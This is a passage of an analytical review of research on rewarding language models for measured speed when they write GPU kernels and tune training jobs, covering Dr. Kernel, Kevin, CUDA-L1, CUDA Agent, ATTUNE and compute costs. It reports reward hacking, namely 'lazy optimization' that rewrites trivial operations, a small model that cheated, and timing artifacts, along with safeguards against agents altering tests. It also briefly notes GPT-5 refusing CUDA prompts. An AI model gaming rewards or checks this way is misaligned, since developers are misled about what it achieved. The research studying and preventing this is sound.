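Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *DR. KERNEL*, trained two open Qwen models, with 8 and 14 billion weights, to write Triton kernels on H100s. They first fine-tuned the models on 8,000 attempts by GPT-5, then ran reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for correctness plus the speedup over PyTorch. The share of Level 2 kernels at least as fast as PyTorch kept rising, but the share at least 1.2 times as fast stopped rising after about 100 steps.

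The researchers call the cause lazy optimization. The model writes a kernel for a minor operation, such as a summation, and leaves the time-consuming ones to PyTorch. The result is correct and runs the new kernel, but it is about as fast as before. In one example, the model's kernel accounted for 0.014% of the GPU time.

The reward encourages this. A lazy kernel that matches PyTorch earns 1 + 1 = 2 almost every time. An ambitious rewrite that would run 1.5 times as fast earns 2.5 if it works and nothing if it doesn't, so its expected reward is higher only if it works more than 80% of the time. A model still learning to write kernels will rarely be that reliable.

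Liu and colleagues first suspected unstable training. Correcting for small numerical differences between the software that generates the attempts and the software that updates the weights made training smoother, but the share of kernels above 1.2× hardly changed. They then used a profiler, a tool that records where the running time goes, to measure the fraction of GPU time spent in the model's own kernels, and added this fraction to the reward. The lazy kernel still gets a reward of about 2, but a rewrite that covers 86% of the GPU time and runs 1.5 times as fast now gets 3.36, so attempting the rewrite has the higher expected reward if it succeeds more than about 60% of the time. They also discarded training examples in which the fraction was below 30%, which removed the lazy kernels from the training data.

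Together these changes raised the share above 1.2×, which for the smaller model went from 5.6% before reinforcement learning to 20.0% at the end. With the added term, however, the reward is no longer purely for speed. Liu and colleagues argue that speed still dominates because the fraction can't exceed 1, but by their formula, a correct kernel that covers 86% of the GPU time and takes twice as long as PyTorch earns 2.36, more than a lazy kernel at full speed. That may be useful as a stepping stone for a model that is learning to fuse operations.

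Baronio and colleagues had seen the same behavior in Kevin. On Level 2 tasks, the model fused the operations that needed little compute and left the convolution to PyTorch. They solved this with the format check that bans all PyTorch operations. The ban is simpler than profiling, but it also rules out library calls that a good engineer would often make, because NVIDIA's libraries already contain excellent code for convolutions.

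A reward for correctness alone gives a model no reason to go beyond lazy kernels. Liu and colleagues tested AutoTriton, an earlier model whose training ignored speed. On Level 2, 30.6% of its kernels were at least as fast as PyTorch, but only 9.2% were at least 1.2 times as fast. TritonRL, also from 2025, rewards the model's plan and its code separately, so that a good plan need not be penalized for bad code. Liu and colleagues criticize it for relying on a language model to judge whether a kernel is genuine, which they consider imprecise. Their own environment, KernelGYM, records which kernels actually run. It also runs each kernel in a separate process, because faulty GPU code often crashes and would otherwise crash the training run too.

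### Raw, capped and stepped rewards

If the reward depends on speed, its designer must decide how much to reward very large speedups. One KernelBench task multiplies a diagonal matrix by an ordinary matrix, and the PyTorch program does this by writing out all the zeros and running a full matrix multiplication. *CUDA-L1* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that its model replaced this with one multiplication per entry, which made the task run 64 times as fast. The gain is real, but it reflects a wasteful reference program more than skill with GPUs. A measurement error can produce an equally large number. If the reward is the raw speedup, a few such cases can dominate the updates.

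All the later systems therefore limit the reward for large speedups. Liu and colleagues cap the speedup at 3×. Li and colleagues rescale the rewards to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then clip them at 1.5. Tehrani and colleagues use a logistic curve, which flattens as the speedup grows.

*CUDA Agent* (Dai, Wu and colleagues, 2026), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, rewards a correct kernel with 3 points if it is more than 5% faster than both eager PyTorch and torch.compile, 2 if it beats only eager mode by that margin, and 1 otherwise. A kernel that fails gets −1.

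The calculation used for lazy optimization also shows how these formulas handle risk. The table compares a safe kernel that matches the baseline with a rewrite that runs 1.5 times as fast if it works. The last column gives the success rate above which the rewrite has the higher expected reward.

| System | Reward for a correct kernel with speedup s | At 1× | At 1.5× | Success rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
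| Kevin, Baronio and colleagues | 0.3 + s | 1.3 | 1.8 | 72% |
| CUDA-L1, Li and colleagues | s, before rescaling and clipping | 1.0 | 1.5 | 67% |
| Dr. Kernel without profiling, Liu and colleagues | 1 + s, with s at most 3 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 80% |
| GPT-5 fine-tuning, Tehrani and colleagues | 1 ÷ (1 + e^(0.8 − s)) | 0.55 | 0.67 | 82% |
| CUDA Agent, Dai and colleagues | 1, 2 or 3 points; −1 for failure | 1 | 3 | 50% |

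The GPT-5 reward encourages the most caution of the five, which fits that model's large gain in correctness and small gain in speed. The CUDA Agent reward most strongly encourages ambitious rewrites, even though it penalizes failure.

Dai and colleagues compared their points-based reward with the raw speedup over torch.compile, again with −1 for failure. The agent trained on raw speedup passed the correctness tests almost as often as the one trained on points (96.8% of tasks against 98.8%). But it beat torch.compile on only 60.4% of tasks, against 96.8%, and its average speedup was 1.25× instead of 2.11×. The researchers attribute the gap to outliers and a bias toward easy kernels. The raw reward may also have discouraged risky rewrites, because a rewrite at 1.5× must succeed more than 80% of the time to have a higher expected reward than a correct kernel that only matches torch.compile.

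This result weakens one argument for using speed as a reward, which is that speed gives a graded signal. The CUDA Agent reward stops rising once a kernel is 5% faster than both baselines, so the agent reached its average speedup of 2.11× without direct reward for most of that gain. Perhaps kernels that beat the compiler at all tend to beat it by a lot. The agent also has written instructions to keep optimizing after it reaches the minimum.

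The result may not hold for every training method. Dai and colleagues use PPO, an older method in which a second network, the critic, predicts the reward and the update compares the attempt with that prediction. Kevin, CUDA-L1 and Dr. Kernel compare attempts at the same task with each other, so an attempt doesn't earn a high reward just because its task is easy. Raw speedups might do less damage in these group-relative methods.

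### Training compared with search

Premise 4 is about training, so it matters how much weight updates add to what a search with a fixed model already achieves. Li and colleagues combine the two in CUDA-L1. Each prompt contains two earlier kernels for the task with their measured speedups. The model has to explain why one is faster, propose a strategy and write a new kernel. The new kernel's speedup then serves both as a reward for the weight update and as material for later prompts. Li and colleagues call this contrastive reinforcement learning, and they measured what each stage of the training added on an A100 GPU:

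| Stage | Tasks more than 1% faster than PyTorch (of 250) | Median speedup | Mean speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on correct kernels from other models | 50 | 1.00× | 1.14× |
| Plus training on its own correct kernels | 175 | 1.09× | 1.36× |
| Plus ordinary group-relative training on speed | 207 | 1.33× | 2.41× |
| Contrastive training on speed instead | 226 | 1.42× | 3.12× |

The reward for speed clearly helped, and showing the model earlier results helped somewhat more. For comparison, Li and colleagues ran an evolutionary search with DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, without changing its weights. The search sped up 162 tasks, with a median speedup of 1.17×.

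The paper's headline result is a mean speedup of 3.12×, but the median better represents a typical task, because one task with a 120× speedup adds almost 0.5 to the mean. A higher average of 18× from an early run was an artifact, because about a third of the kernels did their work in parallel streams of GPU operations that the timer didn't measure.

A larger problem with the comparison with search is that Li and colleagues trained CUDA-L1 on the same 250 tasks they used to test it, as Dai and colleagues point out. This makes CUDA-L1 a powerful way to optimize 250 known programs, but provides little evidence that the model learned anything it could use on a new one. Li and colleagues nevertheless claim that its skill extends to unseen kernels.

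Search can also use a trained model. Makora puts its fine-tuned GPT-5 inside an agent that keeps a pool of good kernels and tries to improve them. The agent beat torch.compile on 72.9% of tasks, with an average speedup of 2.12×. With one attempt and no agent, the fine-tuned model did so on 21.8%, with an average speedup of 0.81×. Tehrani and colleagues' comparison doesn't show how well the agent would do with ordinary GPT-5. Still, going from one attempt to an extensive search added far more speed than the fine-tuning had.

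### Where training breaks down

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already does sometimes, so a model whose kernels all fail learns nothing. Baronio and colleagues found that a model with 7 billion weights cheated and failed to learn. Tehrani and colleagues tried Qwen models with 4 to 32 billion weights, and the reward soon leveled off. But Liu and colleagues succeeded with an 8-billion-weight model after fine-tuning it on GPT-5's attempts, so examples from a stronger model can apparently compensate for low initial ability.

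Training is also prone to collapse. CUDA accounts for less than 0.01% of the code in one large public dataset, so the models assign very low probabilities to much of what they write, and small rounding errors in these probabilities can distort the updates. The first full run of CUDA Agent collapsed after 17 steps. Dai and colleagues reached 150 steps after a longer preparation. They trained the model on single kernels, then on its own successful attempts as an agent, and also trained the critic in advance. Before Kevin's training collapsed, the way the model opened its reasoning changed. QwQ-32B always starts with "Okay," but after about 40 steps it began with phrases like "Okay Amigos". Its output started turning into nonsense some 15 steps after such openings became more common.

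Liu and colleagues found a subtler flaw in how group-relative training treats rare successes. Each attempt is compared with a group mean that includes it, so a success raises the mean it is measured against. This shrinks the update by 6% in a group of 16 attempts and by half in a group of two. The effect is largest for the later turns of long attempts, because fewer attempts get that far. Computing the mean from only the other attempts fixed this, and training kept improving for longer.

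### Unseen kernels, other GPUs and larger programs

Kevin's 100 test tasks were new to the model, but 20 came from KernelBench and Baronio and colleagues wrote the other 80 in the same way. Dai and colleagues object that Kevin's gains may partly reflect adaptation to the benchmark. Tehrani and colleagues' experiments with smaller training sets suggest that this effect can be large. GPT-5 solved 36% of 166 held-out KernelBench tasks before training and 41% after training on 100 random problems from public code. After training on 100 other KernelBench tasks instead, it solved 57%, nearly as many as after training on 1,000 problems from public code (58%).

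CUDA Agent provides the best evidence for transfer to new kernels. Dai and colleagues took operations from PyTorch and a popular library of language models, and had a language model combine up to five at a time into new tasks. They kept 6,000 tasks, excluding any whose code closely resembled a KernelBench task. The base model, ByteDance's Seed1.6, has 230 billion weights and uses 23 billion per token. During training, the agent could take up to 150 turns per task, using ordinary programming tools and a pool of 128 H20 GPUs. File permissions kept it from altering the test and timing scripts. Training raised the share of KernelBench tasks on which it beat torch.compile from 27.2% to 96.8%, and the average speedup of its correct kernels from 0.69× to 2.11×.

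The training tasks still resembled the test tasks. About 84% of them combine exactly two PyTorch operations, and the gains were largest on Level 2, which also consists of short sequences of operations. The average speedup over torch.compile was 2.80× on Level 2, compared with 1.87× on single operations and 1.52× on whole networks. These figures also use the fastest correct kernel from up to 200 turns per task.

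Evidence on other GPUs is thinner. Li and colleagues took kernels that CUDA-L1 had optimized for the A100 and timed them on four other GPUs. The median speedup fell from 1.42× to between 1.18× and 1.34×. The mean rose to 3.85× on the H100, but this was because of one task with a 368× speedup. Without that task, the mean would be about 2.4×. Most of the kernels thus remained useful on other hardware, though with smaller gains. This doesn't show that the trained model can write good new kernels for a GPU that wasn't used in its training, which an AI developer would need when the next generation of chips arrives. Baronio and colleagues also caution that their speedups apply only to the input sizes in the tasks.

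Results on larger programs vary widely. The 14-billion-weight Dr. Kernel model did well on Levels 1 and 2, but on Level 3 only 1.2% of its kernels reached a 1.2× speedup over PyTorch, compared with 12% for GPT-5. CUDA Agent did far better, beating torch.compile on 90% of the Level 3 tasks (the paper's abstract gives 92%), compared with 2% for its base model. Its larger base model, longer attempts and different reward could all have contributed to its better results, but no experiment separates their effects.

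Even Level 3 is much simpler than a training job. Its programs run a network's forward pass on one GPU, without computing gradients or exchanging data between GPUs. Good results there don't show that skill at writing fast kernels extends to choosing a training recipe.

### Trained models and prompted ones

A specialized model has to compete with general models that anyone can prompt. The 14-billion-weight Dr. Kernel model came close to much more capable models on Level 2, where 25.6% of its kernels ran at least 1.2 times as fast as eager PyTorch, compared with 26.7% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 28.6% for GPT-5. With more turns, Dr. Kernel rose to 31.6%, and to 47.8% when Liu and colleagues counted the best kernel from all its turns. The figures for Claude and GPT-5 come from a single turn, so comparing them with these multi-turn results favors Dr. Kernel.

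Most of these gains disappear when the baseline is torch.compile. Only 1.9% of Dr. Kernel's Level 2 kernels, 3.0% of Claude's and 3.6% of GPT-5's were at least 1.2 times as fast as the compiled program. Much of the gain from all three models came from fusion that the compiler could have done automatically.

CUDA Agent has a clearer lead. It beat torch.compile on 96.8% of tasks, while Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which Dai and colleagues gave the same tools, did so on 66.4% and 69.6%. The gap was widest on Level 3, where CUDA Agent beat torch.compile on 90% of tasks, Claude on 50% and Gemini on 52%. OpenAI's GPT-5 models are not in the comparison because they refused the prompts about CUDA.

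All these prompted models date from 2025 and have since been replaced by newer generations, so the lead may have shrunk or vanished, as Kevin's did. In 2025 Kevin outperformed OpenAI's o4-mini and, with the best of its 16 attempts, beat eager PyTorch on 43% of its test tasks. Opus 4.5, without special training by Dai and colleagues, beat eager PyTorch on 90% of KernelBench. Differences in the test tasks and the number of attempts probably don't explain the whole gap. The prompted models may also have practiced on kernels, since their developers may have included such tasks in training.

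Comparing the same model before and after training avoids this problem and tests premise 4 better. Seed1.6 improved greatly on tasks it had not seen, which is good evidence that training on measured speed can teach a transferable skill, at least for kernels. GPT-5 started out stronger and gained much less speed, but its reward was conservative and it had only one attempt per task, so this doesn't show that better models have less to gain.

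## Agents that speed up whole training jobs

The kernel results came from rewards that updated a model's weights. The agents below tune whole training jobs and use speed only as a search score. Their weights don't change from one job to the next, so their results can't test premise 4.

Researchers used timed runs as rewards before language-model agents existed. In *Device Placement Optimization with Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Azalia Mirhoseini and colleagues at Google trained a neural network to choose which processor runs each operation of a program, and rewarded it for shorter measured running times. But they trained a new network for each program, so the method was closer to searching for one good placement than to training a general skill.

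*ASAP* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a more recent agent at Google that proposes how to split training jobs across chips. The paper lists reinforcement learning as future work. Agents with fixed weights are still relevant because they show how far an agent gets without reinforcement learning and what it gets wrong.

### How ATTUNE searches

Fan and colleagues define a campaign as one effort to tune one model on one cluster. It starts from a baseline, which is a recipe that already works. Each candidate recipe runs for a short benchmark and has to beat the leader, the best recipe so far. The operator sets a budget in GPU-hours (one GPU occupied for one hour). The campaign ends when the budget runs out or the agent judges that further search is pointless.

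The agent is Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, with a set of instructions and scripts that Amazon calls a skill. It can use a shell, submit jobs to the cluster, and read the source code of the training framework. One cycle of the search goes like this:

1. The agent ranks possible changes by expected gain and confidence. It draws on its diagnosis of the leader, the record of earlier runs, a catalog of what each setting did in past campaigns, and the options it finds in the source code.
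2. It writes down a hypothesis: which bottleneck the change should shrink, by what mechanism, and by how much.
3. Scripts outside the agent's control copy the baseline job, change only the settings under test, and launch the result.
4. The agent reads the step time, the memory use of each pipeline stage, and how much the steps varied. If the bottleneck is still unclear, it profiles a run, and a script divides each stage's time into computation, communication, work on the host computer, and idling.
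5. The scripts add the run to a permanent ledger, from which a new session can continue after a crash.

The skill also has rules against drawing the wrong conclusion from a few runs. The agent may change only one setting per candidate, or one set of parallelism degrees that depend on each other, so the cause of any gain is clear. It has to read the code behind an option before using it, because some options silently override others. It can't give up on a setting until it has measured two values or reached the setting's limit.

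Two more rules deal with settings that affect each other. When the agent tries a new way of splitting the model, it first turns off the memory-saving settings, since the new split may not need them. If the job then runs out of memory, the agent has to turn them back on and try again before rejecting the split. Once the agent has settled on a split, it retests the options that helped earlier, because they often don't help with a different split.

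The score of a recipe x is its throughput per GPU:

s(x) = Σ tokensᵢ ÷ (|G| × Σ stepTimeᵢ)

Here i runs over the measured steps, tokensᵢ is the number of tokens that all GPUs process in step i, and |G| is the number of GPUs. A score per GPU suits a company that can use spare GPUs for other work better than it suits a team with a deadline, which would care more about total throughput.

Every candidate in a campaign keeps the same model, data, text length, global batch and numerical precision. This rules out some easy ways to raise throughput that would also change what the model learns. A correctness gate rejects other settings also known to change what is learned, and a gain counts only if it exceeds a noise band of at least 3%.

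Some safeguards exist because nobody supervises the search. The scripts refuse to launch a recipe that has already run, so the agent can't just retry it after a crash. They also count failed runs against the budget. The software around the agent blocks it from asking a person questions and from stopping early without giving evidence.

### Where the gains came from

Fan and colleagues tested ATTUNE on eight public recipes. They ran four of NVIDIA's benchmark recipes unchanged, with one campaign each. They adapted the other four to Amazon's training software and ran three campaigns on each. The lower half of the table shows the average gains from these campaigns. The B200 is a newer NVIDIA GPU than the H100.

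| Model | Hardware | What the starting recipe was for | Gain in throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 H100s | The same job | 9.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 8 H100s | The same job | 17.4% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 8 H100s | The same job | 7.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 64 H100s | The same job | 26.4% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 64 B200s | Reinforcement learning on 128 GPUs | 164.2% |
| GLM-4.5 | 128 B200s | H100s | 33.9% |
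| Llama-3.1-405B | 128 B200s | A vendor's benchmark on B200s | 6.8% |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 128 H100s | A vendor's benchmark on H100s | 0% |

The gains on NVIDIA's recipes came from a few changes. For Llama-3.1-70B, the agent switched to a faster attention kernel and dropped context parallelism, which splits each long text across several GPUs. Computation then took up 98.5% of each training step. For Nemotron-3-Nano, the whole gain came from a different kernel for sending tokens to experts. Before tuning, the recipes ran up to 8% slower on Amazon's cluster than NVIDIA had reported. The tuned recipes are 7–26% faster than those untuned runs and 6–17% faster than NVIDIA's published speeds.

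The two largest gains in the table came from recipes written for a different setting. The MiniMax-M2 recipe was written for reinforcement learning and offloaded the optimizer state to the host computer. All three campaigns turned this offloading off and used a deeper pipeline. Turning off offloading alone accounted for about a third of the average gain, and it required no new idea from the agent. Tuning raised MFU from 3.2% to only 8.5%.

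GLM-4.5's recipe was for the H100. The B200 has more than twice the H100's memory and peak arithmetic rate, so the same communication can take up a larger share of each step. The old recipe spread the experts over 16 GPUs on two servers. In all three campaigns, the agent spread them over eight, so the traffic between experts stayed within one server.

Engineers had already tuned the Llama-3.1-405B and Mixtral recipes for the test hardware, which left less to gain from changing settings. The jobs may still have had room to run faster. The tuned Llama-3.1-405B recipe processed 421.9 tokens per second per GPU, while NVIDIA reports 661 for the original recipe in its own training software. ATTUNE can't close that gap because it changes only settings, not the framework's code or kernels.

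A large percentage gain from ATTUNE therefore depends as much on the starting recipe as on the agent. A reward based on such gains would have the same problem. Measuring each job against its own baseline, as suggested in the first section, removes differences between models and hardware, but not differences in how well the baseline was already tuned. An agent that does excellent work on a well-tuned job could earn less reward than an agent that turns off a single bad setting in a poorly tuned job. Group-relative training mostly avoids this by comparing several attempts at the same job.

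Amazon also reports results from nine production jobs, which use three models on different hardware. On average, ATTUNE's recipes are 1.7 times as fast as those of the company's experts. The largest gains again came from how a recipe trades memory for speed. But Fan and colleagues developed ATTUNE on these three models, so the four adapted public recipes are better evidence of how well it works on a new job.

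### ATTUNE compared with other tuners

For MiniMax-M2 and GLM-4.5, Fan and colleagues gave other tuners the same starting recipes, correctness checks and budgets as ATTUNE. Each budget equaled the GPU time of 30 baseline runs, or 530 GPU-hours for MiniMax-M2 and 1,880 for GLM-4.5. One tuner, random search, draws settings at random. Another, Bayesian optimization, uses the scores so far to estimate which settings are promising, and one version of it also skipped recipes that a filter predicted would run out of memory. OptiCo, like ATTUNE, uses language-model agents that launch jobs and read the results, but it can adjust only 11 settings. All values are averages over three campaigns.

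| Tuner | Gain on MiniMax-M2 | Gain on GLM-4.5 | GPU-hours used (MiniMax-M2, GLM-4.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATTUNE | 164.2% | 33.9% | 203, 669 |
| OptiCo | 22.4% | 0% | 386, 1,407 |
| Bayesian optimization | 46.6% | 1.8% | 492, 1,675 |
| Bayesian optimization with memory filter | 55.5% | 3.9% | 489, 1,695 |
| Random search | 32.7% | 7.8% | 487, 1,688 |

ATTUNE clearly leads on MiniMax-M2, where its worst campaign gained 149.8% and the best campaign by any other tuner gained 84.5%. On GLM-4.5 its lead is less clear. One random search found a recipe 23.4% faster than the baseline, about as good as two of ATTUNE's three (22.4% and 24.7%), but the other two random searches found nothing. Random search can evidently succeed by luck on this job, while ATTUNE found at least 22% every time and used less than half the compute.

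The main weakness of random search and Bayesian optimization was wasted runs. Without the memory filter, between 39% and 67% of their launches crashed, hung or ran out of memory. Each failure scored zero, which steers the optimizer away from those settings but doesn't identify why they failed. ATTUNE's agent can read the log to find which part of the job used up the memory, then change that part. The filter cut failures to about 5%, but most of the GLM-4.5 recipes it let through were so much slower than the leading recipe that the tuner stopped them early.

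OptiCo used the same underlying language model as ATTUNE. On MiniMax-M2, it couldn't turn off the optimizer offload because that isn't among its 11 settings. On GLM-4.5, its settings allowed a recipe within 2% of ATTUNE's best, but OptiCo didn't find it. A good recipe there required several changes at once, and OptiCo tried a promising change to tensor parallelism only with shallow pipelines and with expert traffic still crossing between servers.

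The comparison has some weaknesses. Amazon's team wrote the software that connected OptiCo to the cluster, and a team usually knows its own tool best. ATTUNE also started with notes from earlier campaigns, some of them on GLM-5.2, a relative of GLM-4.5. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that this knowledge could explain part of the gain.

### What the agent already knew

Fan and colleagues removed parts of ATTUNE one at a time to find out which ones matter. They used two smaller models on eight H200 GPUs, with five campaigns per version. The full system gained 88.0% on GLM-4.7-Flash and 49.4% on Nemotron-3-Nano. There was again a lot of room for improvement, because both starting recipes were for reinforcement learning and the test jobs were ordinary fine-tuning.

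Without the skill, the agent still gained 66.9% and 42.9%, so most of the improvement came from a general coding agent with access to the cluster and the source code. The skill reduced the share of launches that failed from half to 17% and 32%.

Limiting the agent to OptiCo's 11 settings reduced the gain on GLM-4.7-Flash from 88.0% to 18.1%, because the most valuable change, again turning off the optimizer offload, was not among them. On Nemotron-3-Nano the limit made almost no difference, since the best changes were among the 11 settings. The benefit of letting the agent change anything therefore depends on the job and is hard to predict.

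The most surprising result is that the agent still gained 73.4% and 47.5% when it saw only each run's score and whether it had crashed, with no logs or profiles to diagnose problems. With only five campaigns per version, the differences between these gains and the full system's could be due to chance. Perhaps a capable model can already predict which changes usually help, and needs the logs only for harder cases.

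Fan and colleagues also checked the notes ATTUNE carries from job to job. Of 155 lessons the agent had written in past campaigns, 71 were correct and general as they stood. Another 31 were wrong, and the rest were too broad, had no support in the records, or rested on a single model or campaign. In one GLM-4.5 campaign, the agent followed a wrong note and never found the best way to split the model.

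They then asked Claude Opus 5.5 about 106 entries from the corrected catalog without giving it the notes. Its answers fully matched 19 entries, partly matched 59, and contradicted 27. For example, it predicted that combining operations and overlapping communication with computation would add up to a large gain, but in Amazon's campaigns those options made no difference or made things worse.

Those 27 entries are a reasonable guess at what a speed reward could teach such a model, since the model's beliefs there disagree with measurements. But the agent had also seen real measurements before it wrote the wrong notes, and it generalized too far from a few jobs. Reinforcement learning on a few jobs could produce the same errors, which would be much harder to remove from a model's weights than from written notes.

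The three GLM-4.5 campaigns gained 22.4%, 54.7% and 24.7%, and only the agent in the best one followed the rule about retrying a split with the memory-saving settings turned back on. A search would use these gains to select one recipe. If they were instead rewards for a group of three rollouts, the advantages would be −0.78, +1.41 and −0.63, and the update would make all the agent's decisions in the best campaign more likely on other jobs too, including the retry and any decisions that didn't help. The three campaigns together used about 2,000 GPU-hours, which is a lot for a single group.

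Fan and colleagues propose an easier fix for this failure, enforcing the rule in software so that the agent can't skip it. That is probably the better solution for known mistakes. Reinforcement learning would be more useful for teaching good decisions that nobody has yet written down as rules.

### Narrower systems and what they check

ATTUNE needs its correctness gate because it is free to choose among a training framework's hundreds of settings, some of which change what the model learns. Google's systems avoid much of this problem by changing less. ASAP changes only how a job is split across TPUs, Google's own AI chips. *PROMPTS*, by Ding, Han and colleagues, keeps that restriction and extends the approach to more jobs, including some that run finished models instead of training them.

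| System | What it may change | Who tests the proposals | Check that training is unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATTUNE | Any framework setting that its gate doesn't forbid | The agent | Compares settings, and the loss at the first step |
| OptiCo | 11 fixed settings | The agents | Only that the job runs |
| ASAP | How the job is split across chips | An engineer | Left to the engineer |
| PROMPTS | How the job is split across chips | An engineer | Only that the configuration compiles |

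The entries for OptiCo and PROMPTS's check follow Fan and colleagues' descriptions. A weak check is less worrying in a system that changes only the split, since that shouldn't alter the mathematics. The PROMPTS researchers hold the batch size and compiler settings fixed partly to avoid changes in accuracy. But Fan and colleagues found a few splits that silently broke training in their framework, so even a system that changes only the split needs some check.

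ASAP divides the work between agents. One reads profiles of a finished run and decides whether computation, memory or communication is the bottleneck. Another looks up similar past cases and general advice on scaling, then proposes three ways to split the job and explains each one. Ding and colleagues tested this on three jobs for which Google's engineers had already found a better split, and the agent's top proposal matched theirs every time:

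- On a job with 512 chips, doubling data parallelism and halving sequence parallelism (which divides each text among chips) cut computing time by 28%. This case was in the agent's own database of past solutions, so it mainly tested whether the agent could look up the answer.
- On a job with 16 chips, memory traffic was the bottleneck because every chip held a full copy of the model. Dividing the model four ways raised throughput by 43%.
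- On a job with 256 chips, communication was the bottleneck. Halving model parallelism and doubling data parallelism raised throughput to 2.58 times its old value, but this figure includes a larger batch, so the new split accounts for only part of it.

The chips in the 512-chip job were active 99.73% of the time before anyone changed the split, which is another example of how uninformative such utilization figures are.

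PROMPTS covers eight jobs on 2 to 2,048 chips. The agent always included the split that experts had chosen among its three proposals, and ranked it first in seven of the eight cases. These splits improved performance by 116% on average and by up to 434%. An automated search needed about 50 more test runs per job to find the same split.

That comparison counts the runs until a method reaches the experts' solution. On a new job, nobody knows the solution, so an engineer would also have to decide when to stop testing. Because the experts' solution is the target, neither study can show whether the agent would beat the experts. Amazon's tests are stronger in this respect because its agent had to improve on recipes that experts had already tuned.

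### Anthropic's training-speed test

The systems above mostly choose settings for existing software. Anthropic instead tests each new Claude model on writing new code, by having it speed up a program that trains a small language model. The program runs only on CPUs, and Claude can test and time each version.

Claude Opus 4 reached a speedup of about 3× in May 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 16.5×, according to the system card Anthropic published for it in November 2025. Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52× in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4×.

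The size of these multiples depends on how slow the original program is. Suppose the best version anyone can write takes one second per step. If the original takes four seconds, no model can score above 4×, but if it takes 52 seconds, that same version scores 52×. In the system card for Opus 4.5, Anthropic estimates that a person needs about one hour to reach 4× on a separate GPU kernel test, and eight hours to reach 200×. So a 4× speedup can represent one hour of work or a whole day, depending on the program.

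Anthropic makes the same point and warns against reading the multiple as a speedup of real training. Comparisons within the test are more informative because every version is measured against the same starting program. Mythos Preview's version is about 17 times as fast as Opus 4's and 13 times as fast as the one a person would write in four to eight hours. Anthropic calls this superhuman, which is fair for a few hours of work, but a person with several weeks would presumably get well past 4× too.

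The test is also very different from a frontier run. Its program doesn't use GPUs, so it has none of the traffic between GPUs, idle pipeline stages or GPU memory limits that ATTUNE's agent has to balance. The test measures skill at rewriting a small training program, which is closer to kernel work than to choosing a recipe for a cluster.

Anthropic has since largely stopped relying on such tests. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, it kept its automated research tasks only to compare models over time, because recent models had beaten the best human results on many of them. It did not run the tasks for Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September.

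The Mythos 5.1 card includes an outside assessment by METR, a research organization that measures AI capabilities. In one of METR's tests, a constrained version of the popular NanoGPT training speedrun, Mythos 5.1 did markedly better than Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. METR adds that Anthropic may have optimized the models' training for similar tasks. If this suspicion is right, a leading developer already uses a speed reward for small training jobs. It would also make score and reward harder to distinguish, since a commercial model that searches with fixed weights may have learned from such rewards before its release.

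METR found the model especially strong on tasks with a clear, continuous measure of success and plenty of feedback, as one would expect if the argument for speed rewards is right. The model was still below expert level on tests of open-ended research and conceptual reasoning. METR also suspects that feedback in much of real AI research is sparser and more expensive than in such tests. It is at least more expensive when the task is tuning a job on hundreds of GPUs.

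## What one measurement costs

Premise 3 is that each check takes little enough compute to allow many thousands of trials. This clearly holds for kernels, since several groups have trained models on kernel timings. Timing a whole training job takes much more compute, and Fan and colleagues recorded how much when they tested ATTUNE. Each launch ran 14 training steps, and the last ten determined the score.

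| Job | GPUs | GPU-hours per launch | Minutes per launch | Minutes in the ten scored steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2 | 64 | 17.58 | 16.5 | 6.1 |
| GLM-4.5 | 128 | 62.58 | 29.3 | 15.0 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 128 | 61.38 | 28.8 | 1.7 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 128 | 24.57 | 11.5 | 1.3 |

The minutes are calculated from the launch costs, batch sizes and baseline speeds in the paper. Much of each launch produces no measurement. On Llama-3.1-405B, the scored steps take only 6% of the time, and most of the rest presumably goes to loading the weights and starting the software on 128 GPUs. Timing fewer steps would therefore shorten that job very little.

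### The bill for one policy update

Suppose one update of the agent's weights uses 64 tasks with eight rollouts each, and the agent launches ten test runs per rollout. Ten is realistic, because ATTUNE's campaigns averaged 13.3 launches on MiniMax-M2 and 8.3 on GLM-4.5. One update then takes 64 × 8 × 10 = 5,120 launches.

The table below shows what that costs for four kinds of measurement. The kernel test is an illustration that assumes one minute on one GPU, spent mostly on compiling the kernel and checking its output. Fan and colleagues used the one-server kind of job to find out which parts of ATTUNE matter. The last column assumes 40 updates, the same number as in Kevin's training.

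| Measurement | GPU-hours each | One update | 40 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel test on one GPU | 0.017 | 85 | 3,400 |
| Small training job on one server (8 GPUs) | about 2.3 | about 11,500 | about 460,000 |
| MiniMax-M2 on 64 GPUs | 17.58 | 90,000 | 3.6 million |
| GLM-4.5 on 128 GPUs | 62.58 | 320,000 | 12.8 million |

Checking a formal proof needs only an ordinary CPU. At the other extreme, *LM-SimBench* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, took 2.788 million GPU-hours to train. At the MiniMax-M2 rate, measurements for 31 updates would use as many GPU-hours, on newer and faster GPUs. This excludes running the agent and repeating launches because of noise.

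The measurements also take a long time. The launches for one update would take about 15 hours if spread over 6,144 GPUs, the size of the cluster that trained Reflection AI's Beam. Forty updates would take 24 days, slightly longer than Beam's whole pretraining run.

A 64-GPU training job is small. If a launch on all 6,144 GPUs also took 16.5 minutes, it would use about 1,700 GPU-hours. A single policy update would then need 8.6 million GPU-hours, about three times as many as training DeepSeek-V3 took.

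### Cheap for one run, expensive for a policy

The same launches are a bargain when the goal is to speed up one long run. Fan and colleagues calculate how long a job must train on the tuned recipe before it has saved as many GPU-hours as the search used:

payback in days = campaign GPU-hours ÷ (GPUs × 24 × (1 − 1 ÷ (1 + gain)))

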